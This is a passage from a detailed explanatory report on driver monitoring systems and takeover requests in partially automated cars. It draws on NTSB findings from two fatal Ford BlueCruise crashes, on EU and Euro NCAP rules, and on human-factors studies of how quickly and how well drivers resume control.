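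Crash records can give some indication of missed hazards in manual driving. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite an analysis of British accidents by Brown, in which "looked but failed to see" was the third most common type. That label may depend on what drivers say afterwards, and a driver who never looked has an obvious reason to claim they did.

The cars in the IIHS and HLDI studies were between five and eleven years old in 2024. Newer systems may handle more hazards, but they may also give drivers more reason to stop watching. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to know how far people drive with the automation on, how often they crash while it is on, and what they were looking at just before each crash. Investigators had much of this information for the San Antonio crash, but HLDI's claims data do not include whether the system was on.

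## Driver monitoring, what it measures and what it cannot

Investigators know where the San Antonio driver was looking because his car's driver monitoring system tracked his gaze with a camera. These systems use sensors and software to estimate whether drivers are attentive and warn them if they are not. He looked at his centre screen for four of the last five seconds before the crash, yet the system classified him as attentive throughout. It had not malfunctioned; very brief glances at the road were enough for it to classify a driver as attentive.

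### From sensor to warning

The simplest monitors check the driver's hands. A torque sensor measures the slight twisting force of a hand on the steering wheel, and the car issues a reminder if the sensor detects none for a while. BlueCruise does this in its hands-required mode, with the first reminder after 15 seconds. Some other cars have a touch-sensitive rim, which can detect a hand resting on the wheel without turning it. Neither sensor detects where the driver is looking.

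A camera can provide that. The NTSB describes how the one in BlueCruise works:

1. A camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face.
2. Software estimates the position of the head and the direction of the gaze.
3. The software assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments, the centre screen or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
4. A timer runs while the gaze is outside the windscreen zone. After five seconds, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. (If the driver is looking at the instruments, the first warning is only visual, and the chime follows three seconds later.)
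5. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel. Finally it brakes, either to 10 km/h (6 mph) or to a complete stop.

The estimate of gaze direction can be wrong by up to 4.1°. At the bottom of the windscreen, about 90 centimetres from the driver's eyes, that is an error of 6 or 7 centimetres, small enough for the camera to distinguish a look at the windscreen from a look at the centre screen. On the road 100 metres ahead, the error is about 7 metres, or nearly two motorway lanes, so the camera cannot reliably show which vehicle the driver is looking at. Sorting gaze into zones discards more detail, so a driver staring at a billboard through the windscreen counts as no less attentive than one watching the car in front.

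The system also does not detect drowsiness or intoxication. Ford has a separate feature that infers drowsiness from variations in the driver's steering, so it does not work when the car is steering.

### Two ways to count glances

A monitor needs a rule for when to restart its timer. In the Mach-E, looking at the road for 0.2 seconds resets it to zero. Experiments with short clips of traffic, cited by the NTSB, suggest that this is too lenient. When half of the clips contained a hazard, younger people had to see a clip for about 0.25 seconds to answer correctly 80% of the time, and older people needed about 0.45 seconds. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, people given a brief view missed 57% of the hazards. Driving on a quiet motorway is more like the second case, and the driver must also refocus after looking at a screen.

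Another method keeps a running balance of time spent looking at the road and away from it. AttenD, an algorithm by the Swedish researchers Kircher and Ahlström, gives the driver a buffer of two seconds, which drains in real time while the driver looks away. When the driver looks back, the buffer refills at the same rate after a 0.1-second delay for the eyes to adjust. Glances at the mirrors or speedometer drain it only after a second, because drivers need to make them. AttenD classifies the driver as distracted if the buffer runs out.

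The table shows the results of applying both methods to the San Antonio driver's last six glances, as the NTSB lists them. The AttenD buffer is assumed to have been full at the start.

| Looking at | Duration | Ford's timer at the end (limit 5 s) | AttenD buffer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 0.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 0.9 s |
| Screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | Empty after 0.9 s |
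| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 0.3 s |
| Screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | Empty after 0.3 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 | 0.1 s |

Ford's timer never reaches a third of its limit. The AttenD buffer first runs out 2.3 seconds before the impact, but a warning then would probably have come too late. If the driver had taken 1.5 seconds to respond, he would have had only 0.8 seconds to brake or steer.

AttenD would have made more difference a few seconds earlier. The Ford alerted the driver 8 seconds before the impact, after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds, so that glance began at least 13 seconds before the impact. Starting from a full buffer, AttenD would have warned him 2 seconds into the glance, at least 11 seconds before the impact. The Honda came into view about 12 seconds before the impact.

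Nobody can know whether an earlier warning would have kept his eyes on the road. He had already returned to the screen after the two warnings he did get. The second was no stronger than the first because looking up had reset the warning sequence.

Each of the three glances at the screen would also have seemed acceptable on its own. Guidelines for in-car devices from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recommend that a glance away from the road last no more than two seconds, and all three were shorter. The danger was that he looked at the road too briefly between them.

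### A phone held above the steering wheel

In the Philadelphia crash, the monitoring data looked even more reassuring. The system recorded the driver's gaze on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But a picture the camera saved from two seconds before the impact shows her facing forward, with both eyes open and her forearms on the wheel, while holding a dark object in her left hand. The object is at the edge of the picture and has a straight lower edge, and her thumb is wrapped around the side facing her.

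NTSB investigators tested whether the object could have been a phone that the system failed to detect. They placed a man in the same position in a stationary Mach-E and had him look at several marked points, with and without a phone in his hands. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel without a phone, the software correctly assigned his gaze to the instruments. When he looked at a phone held there, upright or sideways, the software assigned his gaze to the windscreen.

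The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot record an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The software estimates the direction of the driver's gaze but has no information about what the driver sees in that direction.

The test shows that the driver could have used a phone this way without a warning, but it does not prove that she did. The man in the test was about three inches taller than her, and the investigators never had access to her phone. Her phone records rule out a call or text message when she crashed, but they would not show whether she was using an app. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using the phone, and saw its position as a sign that she was avoiding alerts, one of which she had received 26 seconds before the crash. But she may simply have found it a convenient place to hold a phone.

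Several other things had gone wrong. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14–0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired, and cannabis may have added to the effect. She was driving 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Another car had swerved round the stopped vehicles shortly before and may have hidden them from her until late. Prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending when Newsday reported on the NTSB's findings.

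The two Ford crashes are better evidence of how far a driver can disengage before a monitor intervenes than of inattentional blindness. The San Antonio driver was mostly looking at something else, and the Philadelphia driver was intoxicated and probably looking at a phone.

In *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Skores reports that Ford pointed out the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Ford also promised to consider the recommendations seriously. ArcaMax quotes a Ford spokesperson who called alcohol impairment a key factor.

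Both of Ford's points are accurate but do not answer the main criticism. The police saw no sign that the San Antonio driver was intoxicated, although the driver of the stopped Honda was intoxicated. The NTSB objected to how Ford had designed the monitoring, and that objection applies even if every part worked as intended. The NTSB did credit Ford for using a camera, which it considers better than relying on steering torque alone.

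### What the rules require

The European Union now requires new vehicles to warn distracted drivers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) first applied to new models on 7 July 2024 and has covered all new vehicles since 7 July 2026. The *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) require the car to warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h and above, or for 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h. The table gives the distance a car covers within each time limit.

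| Speed | Longest glance before a warning | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 s | 33 m |
| Just under 50 km/h | 6 s | 83 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 49 m |
| 100 km/h | 3.5 s | 97 m |
| 130 km/h | 3.5 s | 126 m |

Manufacturers may add 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions they have declared in advance. At 130 km/h, the car would then cover 181 metres before the warning.

The rule's limits apply only to gaze more than 30° below the driver's eye level, and they exclude the windscreen, the windows and a 10° margin around them. A car therefore does not have to warn a driver who is looking at a phone held in front of the windscreen or staring out of a side window. A centre screen mounted high on the dashboard might also fall partly outside the area they cover.

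The text says that a short glance out of the area and back must not reset the timer, but it lets manufacturers decide what counts as short, provided the limit is at least 50 milliseconds. A manufacturer could therefore let a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer, as Ford did. The official test would not reveal this, because the test driver stares at one point without interruption. The text would not have required a warning during any of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the screen.

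The test conditions are also easier than real driving. Unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise, the test driver has no glasses, hat, mask or beard. (The San Antonio driver was wearing glasses.)

The car may also switch off this distraction warning while a Level 2 system is active, if that system has an "appropriate" driver monitoring system of its own. UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, sets separate requirements for keeping the driver engaged. The EU limits of 3.5 and 6 seconds therefore do not necessarily apply when the car is steering itself. In March 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on the EU approach, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) describes.

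The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which awards cars up to five stars for safety, demands more. It also considers repeated short glances, which its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* defines as a form of distraction that continues until the driver has looked at the road long enough to assess the situation fully. The table compares Ford's system with the EU rule and with Euro NCAP's October 2025 protocol, as the NTSB summarises it. *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) is a newer version, from July 2026.

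| | One long glance | Repeated short glances | Phone use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's system in the two crashes | Warning after 5 s | Not counted | Not detected |
| EU rule | Warning after 3.5 s or 6 s, depending on speed | No requirement | No specific requirement |
| Euro NCAP, October 2025 | Warning after 3 s | Detected after a total of 10 s within 30 s, unless the driver looks at the road for 2 s | Detected in several positions, the highest just below the view through the windscreen |

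Euro NCAP's limit for long glances would have given the San Antonio driver a warning at least 10 seconds before the impact, instead of 8. Its limit for repeated glances might not have helped. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14–20 of the last 30 seconds, but that total includes all of the glance that caused the first alert. The alert came 29 seconds before the impact, so at least four seconds of the glance fell outside the 30-second period. Counting only the time within that period gives a minimum of 10 seconds, which is exactly the limit. He may also have looked at the road for two seconds, which would have restarted the count.

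Euro NCAP ratings are voluntary, as ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) notes, but manufacturers now have more to gain from good driver monitoring. Auto Express reports that drowsiness and distraction alerts used to be worth two points, and that 25 points are available for driver monitoring from 2026.

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together. SAE International never replied, and NHTSA told the NTSB in July 2025 that it had enough expertise to do the work alone. In its 2026 report, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require monitors that add up short glances, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and repeat their alerts soon enough to limit the time drivers look away. The NTSB cannot impose these changes itself. According to Shepardson, NHTSA said it would review the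 recommendations and had three investigations of BlueCruise open at the time.

IIHS has partly filled this gap with its own ratings since 2024. Its testers check how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-shaped object in the driver's hand, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can fool it. Consumer Reports also rates these systems, but the two organisations have reached different conclusions about some of the same cars, so there is still no agreed measure of good monitoring.

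In China, the industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems in September 2025, which included requirements for monitoring the driver.

### Eyes on the road are not enough

Even a monitor that met the strictest of these requirements would mainly check whether the driver is looking, which is the first of the five steps in the supervision chain. Sensors in the steering and pedals register the last step, acting. Nothing in the car directly measures whether the driver has noticed a hazard, understood that the automation will not deal with it, or decided what to do.

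In the Volvo test-track experiments, at least 20 of the 21 drivers who crashed were looking ahead for the last two seconds, so they would have passed a gaze check when they most needed help. A better eye tracker would not solve this problem, because people can look directly at something without noticing it. Eye tracking showed that many of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it.

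A camera might detect other signs that a driver has noticed something, such as a change of expression. But many of the Volvo drivers who crashed had shown surprise in good time and then waited for the car to brake. A monitor that detected their surprise could have mistakenly classified them as having the situation under control.

### Attempts to infer more than gaze

Tivesten, Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars (2019) proposed the Automation Expectation Mismatch algorithm in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*. The algorithm is meant to predict, from drivers' earlier behaviour, which of them will crash when the automation fails. One possible warning sign is how much a driver has watched the road before anything goes wrong.

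Suppose that 70% of drivers who crash watched the road very little beforehand, as did 20% of drivers who do not crash. Used alone, this sign would miss 30% of the drivers who crash. Among the 76 drivers on the test track, it would flag about 15 of the 21 who crashed and 11 of the 55 who did not. That could be useful in an experiment where every driver meets an obstacle. On real roads such obstacles are rare, so almost every driver it flagged would finish the journey safely.

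This makes the flags hard to check and easy to resent, though they can still be correct, since a driver can be unready without meeting a hazard that day. Any patterns found in only 21 crashes may also be specific to those drivers or that test track.

Other researchers have tried to detect cognitive distraction, in which a driver's eyes are on the road but their thoughts are elsewhere. In *Real-Time Detection of Driver Cognitive Distraction Using Support Vector Machines*, Liang, Reyes and Lee (2007) had ten people drive a simulator with and without a distracting task. They trained software to detect from eye movements and driving performance whether a driver was doing the task. Different versions of the software were right 81% of the time on average, and the best reached 96%.

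Even these figures would mean many false alarms in everyday use. Suppose a driver is cognitively distracted 10% of the time, and the software is right 81% of the time whether or not they are distracted. Out of 1,000 moments, it would flag 81 of the 100 distracted ones and 171 of the 900 attentive ones, so about two thirds of its warnings would be false. With 96% accuracy, more than a quarter would still be false.

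The method has two further drawbacks for monitoring someone who is supervising automation. The best version summarised behaviour over 40 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph covers about 1.25 kilometres. It also relied partly on how people drove, and a car that controls its own steering and speed removes most of that evidence, as it does for Ford's drowsiness feature.

### False alarms and drivers who learn the timing

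Like any other observer, a monitor needs a criterion, in this case for what counts as distraction. A shorter time limit for looking away from the road catches more dangerous glances but also interrupts more drivers who are doing nothing wrong. Drivers annoyed by the warnings may ignore them or turn them off. The EU rule lets drivers turn them off, although the system switches back on the next time they start the car.

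The EU text tells manufacturers to keep false alarms to a minimum, but a car can fail the official spot check only by missing distraction. That gives manufacturers a clearer target for misses than for false alarms. Euro NCAP partly remedies this by also having its staff assess each car on real roads. Its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) says that a feature may lose its points if it has serious problems with driver acceptance.

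Drivers who leave the monitor on may learn to meet its requirements without paying more attention. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot monitored drivers only through steering torque. If the sensor detected no hands, the car showed a reminder, which drivers could dismiss by nudging the wheel, tapping the indicator stalk or turning a dial. If they did nothing, the warnings escalated until the car slowed to a stop and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

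In just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. These were false alarms about the drivers' hands, although some drivers may still have been looking at a phone. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

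Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Warning systems are usually judged by whether people respond, and by that measure the reminders were working better. But around each reminder, the drivers also spent more time looking away, doing other things and keeping both hands off the wheel, and they took their hands off again sooner after it ended. They had apparently learned how long they could wait and what would make the reminder stop.

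Fourteen drivers are too few to show how common this is, and the study did not measure whether they missed more hazards. But evidence from an earlier crash fits the pattern. A Tesla driver who died in Williston, Florida, in 2016 had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of his trip, and according to the NTSB, the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

A camera is harder to satisfy than a torque sensor because the driver at least has to look up. Drivers may still learn to alternate long glances at a screen with short glances at the road, particularly if a very short glance resets the timer. There is no evidence that the San Antonio driver had learned to do this deliberately. Someone reading a map might also make glances of 1 to 1.6 seconds.

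A cumulative limit with a longer reset would make such a rhythm less effective, and a lockout would give drivers a reason to avoid repeated warnings. Neither measure would show whether a driver who looks up for two seconds has noticed anything.

The NTSB therefore sees monitoring as only part of the solution and prefers systems designed to keep drivers involved. One such design lets the driver and the car share the steering. If the car yields easily to the driver's hands, it follows the centre of the lane less precisely, and the driver can feel that it needs correcting. Research that the NTSB cites found that this design improved engagement, but it works only in systems that require hands on the wheel. BlueCruise allowed drivers to make small steering corrections of this kind, but the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel and the Philadelphia driver seemed to be resting her forearms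 on it. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel may achieve little by itself, since the Volvo drivers who had to do so crashed about as often as the others.

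## Handing control back to the driver

A driver monitoring system is meant to keep the driver ready for a failure that may come without warning. If the car can detect that it is about to reach a limit, it can instead alert the driver to take over. How well this works depends largely on how much time the driver has to respond.

### With and without a takeover request

*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) distinguishes prompted events, in which the car issues a takeover request, from unprompted events, in which the driver alone must see the need to act. The events in the Volvo test-track experiments, where 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle, were unprompted. After a takeover request, the driver no longer has to work out that the automation will not handle the situation (the third step in the supervision chain), and can start getting ready before the hazard is visible.

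A Level 2 car may also give a warning, for example when its steering assistance switches off, but the driver cannot count on getting one. The hazard may be one the designers didn't build the system to handle, such as a stationary vehicle ahead of a car using BlueCruise at high speed, or one the system should have handled but didn't. An owner's manual can describe a known limitation but not an unforeseen fault. Both look the same to the driver, because the car carries on without a warning.

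Merat and colleagues, whom Pipkorn cites, call a driver "in the loop" when controlling the car and watching the road, "on the loop" when only watching, and "out of the loop" when not watching. A Level 2 driver is supposed to stay on the loop, while a Level 3 driver may be out of it, playing a game on a tablet, and has to resume both watching the road and controlling the car when taking over.

### From the alert to the manoeuvre

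Suppose a Level 3 car issues a takeover request because of roadworks ahead. The driver with the tablet has to do the following:

1. Notice the alert and understand that it is a request to take over.
2. Look up from the tablet, at the instruments or the road.
3. Put the tablet down, hold the wheel, find the pedals and switch the automation off. (In Pipkorn's test car, this meant pressing two buttons.)
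4. Build up a picture of the traffic, including what is behind and alongside.
5. Decide whether to brake, steer or simply drive on.
6. Carry out the manoeuvre and settle back into normal driving.

After a takeover request, some drivers take hold of the wheel before they look up, and many glance away again afterwards. In experiments, drivers looked at the road ahead less than manual drivers did for up to 15 seconds after the request.

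Most studies report takeover time, which here means the time from the request until the driver switches off the automation or starts to brake or steer. It always includes the alert and the movement of the hands or feet. But a driver can grab the wheel and press the buttons without looking in a mirror, so a short takeover time may mean the driver skipped the fourth and fifth stages.

### How long drivers take

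Takeover times vary enormously. According to Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found times between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing urgent was happening. A few drivers took much longer than the rest, so Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should report the whole distribution instead of an average. (Pipkorn gives a range of 0.7 to 23.8 seconds for their study and a later meta-analysis together. The upper limits do not match, but the spread is huge either way.)

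The slow drivers matter most for safety. If a car gives drivers ten seconds to take over and 2% of them need longer, drivers will miss the deadline on one request in 50, however quick the average driver is.

A meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2019) covered 129 studies. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, reports that the urgency of the situation and the form of the takeover request affected how quickly drivers took over. Pipkorn adds that takeover time also depends on whether drivers are doing other tasks, especially ones that involve holding something, and on whether they have practised the handover.

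Drivers also take control more slowly when they get more warning. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites earlier evidence that takeover time rises by 0.2–0.3 seconds with each extra second of warning. With ten seconds' warning instead of four, drivers would therefore take control about 1.2–1.8 seconds later, but they would still gain more than four seconds to look around and act.

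Speed can come at the expense of quality. In a simulator study by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers who had five seconds acted sooner than those who had seven, but generally handled the situation worse. The researchers broke the takeover into smaller parts, such as the time to look at the road and the time to put hands on the wheel. They also measured how violent the manoeuvre was, by combining the strongest braking or acceleration with the strongest sideways acceleration:

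Combined acceleration = √(a_long² + a_lat²)

A driver who brakes at up to 6 m/s² and swerves at up to 4 m/s² scores √(36 + 16), or about 7.2 m/s². That is close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road, so the driver has little grip left for a further correction.

### Hands return before understanding

Lu cites research by Zeeb and colleagues in which drivers grasped the wheel quickly but still had a poor understanding of the traffic. Some experiments have measured takeover times of around one second, which is too short for anyone to work out what the surrounding vehicles are doing.

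To find out how long that takes, Lu and colleagues showed 34 people video clips of traffic that lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, people placed cars on a diagram of the road and indicated how fast each was going relative to their own. Their awareness of the number of cars improved with longer clips and levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. In the longer clips, people looked at the mirrors less often, perhaps because they had worked out the overall pattern and were studying individual cars.

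In a second experiment, 32 people watched clips in which the car ahead sometimes slowed to a stop. They then chose between braking, steering left, steering right and not taking over. After watching for nine seconds, they chose correctly in only 75% of the dangerous scenes. When a dangerous clip lasted one second, the hazard ahead kept people from checking the rear-view mirror, so they knew less about the traffic behind them.

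The participants sat at a screen with no car to control, so the results may not carry over exactly to the road. A driver can brake without counting every car, but has to know whether the next lane is free before swerving into it. Someone who has their hands on the wheel after two seconds may need another five or more to find out.

### A takeover at simulated roadworks

Pipkorn's second experiment tested what happens when drivers get the request early. It used a Volvo that appeared to drive itself on a test track, but a test driver in the back seat controlled it with a hidden steering wheel and pedals. Seventeen people each met a simulated roadworks zone three times: once while driving manually, once after 4 minutes of automation and once after 14 minutes (Pipkorn, 2021). During the automated periods, they played a game on a tablet.

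In *Automation aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues tested drivers who were asked to take control 5–6 seconds before the car in front changed lane and revealed cones. All 17 drivers took control in time and avoided the cones. They started steering at about the same time as in manual driving or earlier, whether the automation had been on for the shorter or the longer of two periods. Their speed and acceleration were slightly higher after automation than in manual driving.

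Earlier simulator studies had found much worse driving after a takeover. Pipkorn thinks the most likely reason is timing. In those studies the takeover request and the hazard appeared together, so the drivers had to put down what they were doing, while the manual drivers they were compared with could react at once. If everyone needs one second to respond to a hazard, and people coming out of automation need two more to get their hands on the wheel, they will respond two seconds later than manual drivers even if automation hasn't affected their awareness or skill. A fair test has to separate this delay from any mental effect.

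The result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The participants were Volvo employees who had already encountered the same roadworks, so the cones were hardly a surprise by the last drive. The takeover request therefore should not get all the credit for the difference between this experiment and the one without takeover requests, in which more than a quarter of drivers crashed into something unexpected.

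A later test-track study came closer to that situation, with a stationary object that appeared when the car in front pulled out. According to Pipkorn, the study compared take-over requests issued 9 and 18 seconds before the car would reach the object. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving*, concluded that earlier requests enable safer responses.

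### Readiness under load

A driver whose hands are free may still be thinking about something else. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 people in a simulator with automation that gave a spoken request to take control. Before the request, participants did nothing, held a conversation or did a memory task that required them to keep track of what they had heard two items earlier. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped, or a crashed vehicle in the left lane.

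Drivers with no other task took much longer to deal with the pedestrian than with the crashed vehicle, averaging about 15 seconds and 8.6 seconds respectively. The conversation and the memory task changed these averages by less than a second, and neither effect was statistically significant.

This doesn't show that mental load is harmless at a handover. Azimi and colleagues measured the time from the driver's first control input until the driver had cleared the hazard, so they left out the period in which a distracted driver would be slow to react. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, and the estimates are rough enough that the memory task could have added more than two seconds. Both tasks left people's eyes and hands free, unlike the tablet game in Pipkorn's experiment.

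The participants also rated takeovers as less mentally demanding after the memory task than after doing nothing, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Drivers' own ratings may be a poor guide to their readiness.

### Takeovers on real roads

In an experiment, the request marks the start of the takeover, but on real roads, drivers of Level 2 cars often decide for themselves when to take over. Wang and Zhou used openpilot, add-on software that can either drive the car or record what the manufacturer's own system does, to collect 16,446 such takeovers by 364 drivers. They checked the recordings by hand and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or continued following another car, which excluded cases where the driver only wanted to turn or change lane.

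In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation disengaged. The driver typically acted only 0.08 seconds earlier, largely because pressing the brake usually switches the system off. Researchers who treat disengagement as the start of a takeover will therefore often miss the driver's first action, and they have no record of when the driver first saw a problem.

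Danger can keep increasing after the driver takes control. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time-to-collision (the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

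Time-to-collision can fall even when the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. If a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, its time-to-collision is 4 seconds. If braking then reduces the closing speed by 2 metres per second every second, the gap stops shrinking at 15 metres, but time-to-collision still falls to about 3.9 seconds before it starts to rise. The 78.5% therefore includes many takeovers that were probably under control.

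Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, and in 323 of them the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 40% of those 323, the time-to-collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. In 97 of them, the video showed a vehicle ahead that the car's recorded data missed, registered late or described inconsistently. The recordings do not show which part of the system was responsible, but the automation cannot issue a takeover request for a vehicle it has not registered.

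Drivers were also more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking predicted. This fits the idea that supervisors compare the car's behaviour with what they would do, although adding the comparison improved predictions of takeovers only slightly. The dataset includes only drivers who intervened, so it cannot show how many others saw a problem and waited, or never saw it.

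### How much road a handover needs

The distance a car needs in order to stop has two parts, one for the time before braking and one for the braking itself:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the time before the brakes take effect, and a is the deceleration. At 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second), a car braking hard at 8 m/s² needs 36.1²/16, or about 81 metres, to stop. If an obstacle becomes visible at 100 metres, the brakes must take effect within the first 19 metres, which the car covers in about half a second.

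The table assumes the same hard braking at three speeds, and that the car holds its speed until the driver brakes.

| Speed | Braking distance | Time to react if the obstacle appears at 100 m | Distance needed if braking starts after 2 s | After 7 s | After 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 17 m | 5.0 s | 51 m | 134 m | 184 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 1.9 s | 104 m | 243 m | 326 m |
| 130 km/h | 81 m | 0.5 s | 154 m | 334 m | 443 m |

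A driver travelling at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking will hit the obstacle at about 86 km/h. On a slippery road that limits deceleration to 4 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 163 metres, and even a driver who braked instantly would hit the obstacle.

In Lu's experiment, people's awareness of the traffic levelled off after seven seconds at the earliest. At 130 km/h, the car must issue the request 334 metres before an obstacle to give the driver those seven seconds and enough room to stop. Swerving may take less road than stopping, but it requires knowledge of the neighbouring lanes, which drivers are slow to rebuild. The car can give the driver some extra time by slowing down as soon as it issues the request.

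No design can hand over control safely half a second before the last chance to brake. When an obstacle appears this late, either the automation has to brake or swerve by itself, or the driver must already be watching the road.

### What happens if the driver does not respond

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which are Level 3 systems. It calls the takeover request a "transition demand". Pipkorn describes the sequence in the 2020 draft:

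1. The system recognises that it will have to stop driving. The reason may be an event that it knew about when the driver switched it on, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks.
2. It issues a transition demand.
3. The driver deactivates the automation and takes over.
4. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand.

The ten seconds give a slow driver a chance to take over, and the car must keep driving in the meantime. A Level 3 car must also handle events such as another vehicle cutting in, or the car ahead pulling out and revealing an obstacle, without the driver's help.

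As Pipkorn points out, the rule assumes that the system can detect a problem more than ten seconds ahead. The UN adopted the regulation in June 2020 for speeds up to 60 km/h, at which a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds. Braking gently to a stop, at 4 m/s², brings the total to about 200 metres. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h, at which the total is about 520 metres. A map can give that much notice of a motorway exit, but not of an object that has just fallen off a lorry.

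The minimal risk manoeuvre can also be dangerous. If the car stops in its lane, it becomes the same kind of hazard as the stationary Honda in San Antonio, because the drivers behind must notice it in time.

Few manufacturers have brought Level 3 cars to market. Honda leased a small number of Legend saloons with a traffic-jam system in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3 in 2024. Manufacturers can add or withdraw such features each model year, so the Level 3 cars on sale in October 2026 may be different.

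### Asking drivers to look before they have to act

Splitting the handover into two steps is one way to gain time. The car first issues a monitoring request, which tells the driver to watch the road because a takeover may be necessary. It issues a takeover request only if the driver does need to take over.

Lu and colleagues tested monitoring requests with 41 drivers in a simulator. Twelve seconds before reaching a pedestrian crossing, the car asked the driver to monitor the road. If pedestrians stepped into the road, it issued a takeover request five seconds before it would have hit them. On other drives, the same people got only the takeover request. With the monitoring request, drivers looked at the road when asked and then took over better. They also reported a lower workload, trusted the system more and found it more acceptable.

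The two requests were roughly seven seconds apart, about the shortest time that people needed in Lu's video experiment. Drivers who got both requests therefore had seven more seconds of warning, which complicates the comparison. A single takeover request at 12 seconds might have worked as well, but it would have forced people to take control at every crossing, including the empty ones.

Drivers may learn to ignore monitoring requests if most of them lead to nothing. If pedestrians cross on one approach in 20, for example, nothing will happen after 19 requests in 20. The car also has to predict where trouble is likely. Detailed maps can show crossings and junctions, but not a broken-down car.

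### Telling drivers how sure the car is

An uncertainty display continuously shows the driver how well the automation is performing. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) describe three earlier designs. One used gesturing smileys and increased trust. Another used seven bars and lowered trust, but may have made it more accurate. The third used a heartbeat that quickened as fog thickened. It helped people divide their attention more appropriately but interfered with their other task, so drivers might turn it off.

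Gerber and colleagues had 215 people take a 14-minute automated drive in a simulator, with entertaining videos projected over the road ahead. One group saw just the videos. A second also saw, beside the picture, coloured bars that grew and turned red as the car's uncertainty rose. For a third group, a message to check the environment replaced the picture whenever uncertainty was high, while the sound continued. The fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions.

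| Group | Average time spent looking at the video display |
|---|---|
| Videos only | 473 s |
| Bars | 512 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 s |

The bars alone did not reduce viewing time, and the small increase could be due to chance. The interruptions reduced viewing by about a fifth. People with interruptions looked at the display less even while the video was playing, as if they had learned to keep checking the road.

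This study measured where people looked, so it doesn't show whether they would have taken over any better. The uncertainty was also artificial, based on ratings by eighteen experts who had watched the drive and judged how difficult each moment was. A real car would have to estimate its own uncertainty, and might display high confidence while heading for an object that its sensors had missed. A driver who relied on the display would then be least prepared for the most dangerous failures. Interruptions also take away some of the free time that people buy a Level 3 car to gain.

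### Sharing the steering wheel

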